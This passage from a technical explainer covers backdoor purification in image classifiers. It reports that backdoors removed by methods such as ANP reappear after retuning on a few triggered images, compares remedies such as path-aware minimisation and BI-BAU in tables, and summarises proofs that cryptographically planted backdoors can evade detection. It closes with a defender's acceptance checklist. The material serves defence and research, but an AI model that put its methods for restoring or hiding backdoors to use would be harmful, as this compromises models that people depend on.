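| ANP | 4.24% → 100% | 0.30% → 54.93% | 0.44% → 82.74% | 0.92% → 97.92% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% → 100% | 5.77% → 100% | 1.63% → 93.99% | 2.49% → 99.29% |
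| FT-SAM | 2.14% → 100% | 2.01% → 78.93% | 4.80% → 72.20% | 3.14% → 97.91% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.78% → 100% | 0.81% → 99.87% | 0.63% → 85.53% | 0.41% → 90.36% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08% → 100% | 0.00% → 99.80% | 2.46% → 68.57% | 2.64% → 99.97% |

After feature shift tuning, a single triggered image among 1,000 restored the Blended backdoor almost completely. Clean accuracy stayed at about 93.9%, so an owner who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor's return. The average recovery for ANP was about 82%, close to the 85% for feature shift tuning. Results were similar with other networks, datasets and poisoning rates.

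The comparison with the never-backdoored model is essential because any model will learn a backdoor from enough triggered images. The model tuned on the true trigger, which appeared in 10% of its tuning images, shows that a purified model can pass the test.

Later results are more mixed. In the 2026 paper that introduced BI-BAU, Zhu and colleagues ran a retuning attack on models purified with true triggers. The ASR averaged 10.04% over ten attacks, but was 70.80% for a reflection backdoor. Their BadNets model purified with ANP reached only 3.60%, compared with 100% in the earlier tests. A retuning result therefore means little without a control that went through the same test.

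### The straight line between two models

Min and colleagues use linear mode connectivity to explain the difference. Two networks are connected in this sense if the error stays low everywhere on the straight line between their weights. A stretch of high error on this line is called a barrier, and it suggests that the networks lie in separate low-error regions, or basins.

The researchers applied this idea to errors on triggered images. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed low along the whole line between a model purified by an ordinary method and one tuned on the true trigger, so both appear to lie in the same backdoor-free region. But on the line from each model back to the backdoored model, as described earlier, the backdoor returned much sooner for most of the models purified by ordinary methods than for the one tuned on the true trigger.

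The weights of these models therefore seem to lie close to the region where the backdoor works, and training on a few triggered images can be enough to move them back into it.

The explanation fits the retuning results, but retuning need not follow the straight line, which is only one of many paths. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can draw the curve only with a reconstructed trigger or a probe, and the result is only as good as that substitute.

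### Does it matter if the attacker has to retrain the model?

An attacker who can retrain a model doesn't need a leftover backdoor, because they can plant a new one. Min and colleagues themselves call the retuning attack impractical because it requires changing the model's weights. For a model whose weights never change again, a low ASR on the true trigger matters most, and a poor retuning result is mainly a warning about the purification method.

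Many models are later updated, though. An attacker who can only slip a few files into the data for an update may get just one or two triggered examples into the training. In the CIFAR-10 tests, that was too little to plant a backdoor in a clean model but often enough to restore an old one. Min and colleagues also report that altered inputs can sometimes reactivate a leftover backdoor without any change to the weights.

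The retuning test matters a great deal for a model that will train on outside data or that other people will fine-tune, and less for one that stays unchanged on the owner's machines.

### Training further away from the backdoor

Path-aware minimisation, the remedy proposed by Min and colleagues, tries to put more distance between the purified model and the backdoored one. It uses the clean set together with images that contain triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF and carry their correct labels. Each update works as follows:

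1. Find the direction from the current weights $\theta$ back to the backdoored weights $\theta_B$.
2. Take a temporary step of length $\rho$ in that direction:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \rho\,\frac{\theta_B - \theta}{\lVert \theta_B - \theta\rVert_2}.$$

3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $\tilde\theta$.
4. Apply that gradient to the current weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde\theta)$, with learning rate $\eta$.

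At the very start $\theta$ equals $\theta_B$ and the direction is undefined, so a program has to begin with an ordinary step.

Suppose the backdoor works on the line up to a distance $r$ from $\theta_B$. Ordinary training on triggered images with correct labels has little left to correct once $\theta$ is just beyond $r$. With path-aware minimisation, the temporary weights $\tilde\theta$ still produce errors there because they are closer to the backdoored model by $\rho$, so training continues to move $\theta$ until it is about $r+\rho$ from $\theta_B$. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at shifted weights, but it shifts them in the direction that raises the clean loss, which need not lead towards the backdoor.

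On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 2.24% after purification and 4.55% after retuning. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by almost five points. The average ASR there rose to 7.48% after retuning, and the ASR for the SSBA attack was 14.26%.

The researchers set $\rho$ to 0.5 for some CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for others, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose $\rho$ this way. They suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed threshold, such as 92%, and report that results change little when $\rho$ is above 0.3. The method also inherits the weaknesses of BTI-DBF. When Zhu and colleagues tested it on ten attacks, ASR after retuning averaged 45.18% and was 82.50% for the reflection backdoor.

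### Defining complete removal

Zhu and colleagues start from a stricter goal than a low ASR. Let $f_c$ be a model that has learned only the clean task, $f_u$ the purified model, and $B(x)$ an input with the trigger. Unlearning is complete if, for every input in the clean and triggered data,

$$f_u(x) = f_c(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_u(B(x)) = f_c(B(x)).$$

A backdoor can be defined as removed if the purified model treats triggered inputs exactly as a clean model would. A model that merely avoids the target class on triggered inputs would fail this definition despite having a very low attack success rate (ASR). The definition compares only outputs, so a model could satisfy it and still have weights close to those of a backdoored model. The retuning test therefore remains useful. A defender also can't check the definition directly, because that would require both the trigger and the clean model.

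The researchers derive a condition for training that comes close to this goal. They use the linear approximation described earlier, in which outputs change in proportion to the weights. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ be the weights before any training, $\theta_c$ those after learning the clean task, and $\theta_B$ those after also learning the backdoor. For each training example $x_u$ used for unlearning, the gradient should satisfy

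$$\nabla_\theta f(x_u) \parallel (\theta_B - \theta_c) \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla_\theta f(x_u) \perp (\theta_c - \theta_{\text{init}}).$$

The left-hand condition aligns unlearning with the backdoor task, so that training can reverse the change the backdoor made. The right-hand condition keeps unlearning orthogonal to the clean task, so that it doesn't disturb what the model learned from that task. Both can hold only if the backdoor and the clean task changed the weights in orthogonal directions. If the directions overlap, as they do for attacks with low orthogonality, removing the backdoor thoroughly must reduce accuracy somewhat.

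BI-BAU, short for blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning, approximates these conditions without the trigger or the clean model. The version for an unknown target class repeats two steps:

1. For each clean image, search for a small change that makes the original suspect model give a wrong answer while the current model still recognises the image. The search also favours changes whose effect on the features points in the direction of the backdoor, which it estimates from the difference between the old and current classifier heads.
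2. Train the current model on the changed images with their correct labels, together with the clean images. One penalty holds the weights that matter for clean images near their old values, as in elastic weight consolidation. Another term encourages changes to the weights that matter for the altered images.

Testing the parts separately on four attacks supports the earlier warning that protecting against forgetting can preserve a backdoor. Adversarial training without the extra terms left an average ASR of 65.67% after retuning. Adding only the terms that protect clean performance raised it to 74.62%. Adding only the terms that target the backdoor lowered it to 6.82% but also reduced clean accuracy from 85.12% to 80.82%. With all the terms included, the ASR was 5.50% and clean accuracy was 84.16%.

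### How BI-BAU holds up after retuning

The table shows averages over ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a clean set of 5% of the training data. The suspect models had an average clean accuracy of 90.32%.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR after purification | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the true trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |
| BI-BAU, unknown target class | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |
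| Path-aware minimisation | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |

BI-BAU worked almost as well as tuning on the true trigger, which no ordinary defender can do. However, it lowered accuracy by about six points, and some backdoors partly returned after retuning, with an ASR of 33.77% for SIG and 20.92% for Narcissus. On a vision transformer taken from CLIP, the ASR after retuning averaged 19.30% and was 54.98% for BadNets, and accuracy fell by eight points. When Zhu and colleagues designed attacks to make triggered and clean features overlap even more, the ASR stayed low but accuracy fell by about 18 points.

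The developers ran these tests themselves, and only on image models and CLIP. The results are still the best evidence so far that a defender can withstand a retuning attack without knowing the trigger.

Internal measurements were a poor guide to which models would pass. The researchers also computed a backdoor existence coefficient, which compares backdoor-related activity in the layers of the purified and backdoored models. For WaNet, the coefficient was 0.1765 after SAU and 0.1764 after BI-BAU, but after retuning, the ASR was 96.10% for the SAU model and 12.80% for the BI-BAU model. Unless the two measurements came from different training runs, models with similar backdoor-related activity can differ greatly in how well they resist relearning the backdoor.

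### What theory rules out

Better tests can catch more backdoors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some cannot be detected by any efficient test. They construct such backdoors in two ways, which rest on different assumptions.

One kind of backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. An attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier so that a slight change to an input, made with the key, changes the output. As long as nobody can forge signatures, a tester who only queries the model can't find an input on which it differs from the original. This guarantee doesn't cover someone who reads the weights or the architecture and might notice the added signature check. These backdoors have also been shown to persist under gradient descent,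 so further training may not remove them.

The other kind stays hidden even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. The proofs cover two simple types of model, those built on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. They assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including lattice problems of the kind used in cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the extent to which these backdoors can be made to persist under gradient descent.

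If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the results rule out a test that could certify every possible model as clean. They don't show that an ordinary BadNets or Blended backdoor is undetectable.

Backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned data are easier to deal with in one respect, because the attacker can't make the rule that recognises the trigger cryptographically hard to reconstruct. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The model learns this rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can repeat the training and obtain a model that recognises the trigger about as accurately.

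However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are normally unavailable. They may turn up after an incident, so it is worth keeping every input suspected of triggering a backdoor. The proof covers only reconstruction, not detection or removal. It also excludes the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, which hide information in the weights or in the random numbers used for training.

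A backdoor may be removable even if no one can detect it, and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies this case. If the suspect model looks exactly like a clean one, a guarantee of removal has to rest on other information, such as knowledge of the task or a limit on the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence of this kind, which adds random noise to each input before the model classifies it and requires the defender to know how much the trigger can change an input. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can design a trigger to withstand it, and enough noise to stop a strong trigger may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

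### An acceptance checklist

No one has tested these checks as a complete procedure. Failing any of them is a reason to reject the purified model, but passing them all doesn't prove that it is clean. The owner should write down the passing threshold for each check before seeing any results.

1. **Records.** Keep an unaltered copy of the suspect model. Note where the clean set came from, which method and settings the purification used, and how many updates it made.
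2. **Clean accuracy.** Compare the old and new models on the same held-out inputs, overall and for each class. An acceptable loss might be two points.
3. **Changes to the weights.** Confirm that every layer meant to change did change. Reject a fine-tuning run that left the weights almost where they were.
4. **Trigger search.** Search the suspect model, the purified model and, if possible, a trusted model of the same kind. Use a different search method from any used in the purification. A pattern that worked on the suspect model should now work no better than on the trusted model, and the purified model should give the correct labels, not just different wrong ones.
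5. **Probes.** Plant several backdoors with different kinds of trigger in copies of the suspect model. Purify the copies with the same method and settings, without using the probes' triggers. Test each probe on at least 300 inputs and reject the method if any probe still works clearly more often than on a model without it.
6. **Retuning.** Retrain the purified copies for a few epochs on clean data plus a few examples with the probe's trigger and the attacker-style label. Do the same with the purified model that never contained the probe, which serves as the control. Use few enough triggered examples that the control hardly learns the backdoor. If a probe returns much faster than in the control, the method suppresses backdoors without removing them. Delete all the retrained copies afterwards.
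7. **Known incidents.** If suspicious inputs exist from real use, test them on both models. If they reveal the trigger, tune the model on triggered examples with correct labels and hold some back for testing.
8. **The final version.** Run the accuracy checks and trigger search on the exact file that will go into use, after any compression or merging of adapters. Repeat them after every later update to the weights.
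9. **A plan for failure.** If a check fails, go back to the copy of the suspect model and try a stronger method, or replace the model. Don't keep adjusting the purification until the same tests pass, because those tests then stop being independent evidence. Use new probes and new held-out inputs for the next attempt.
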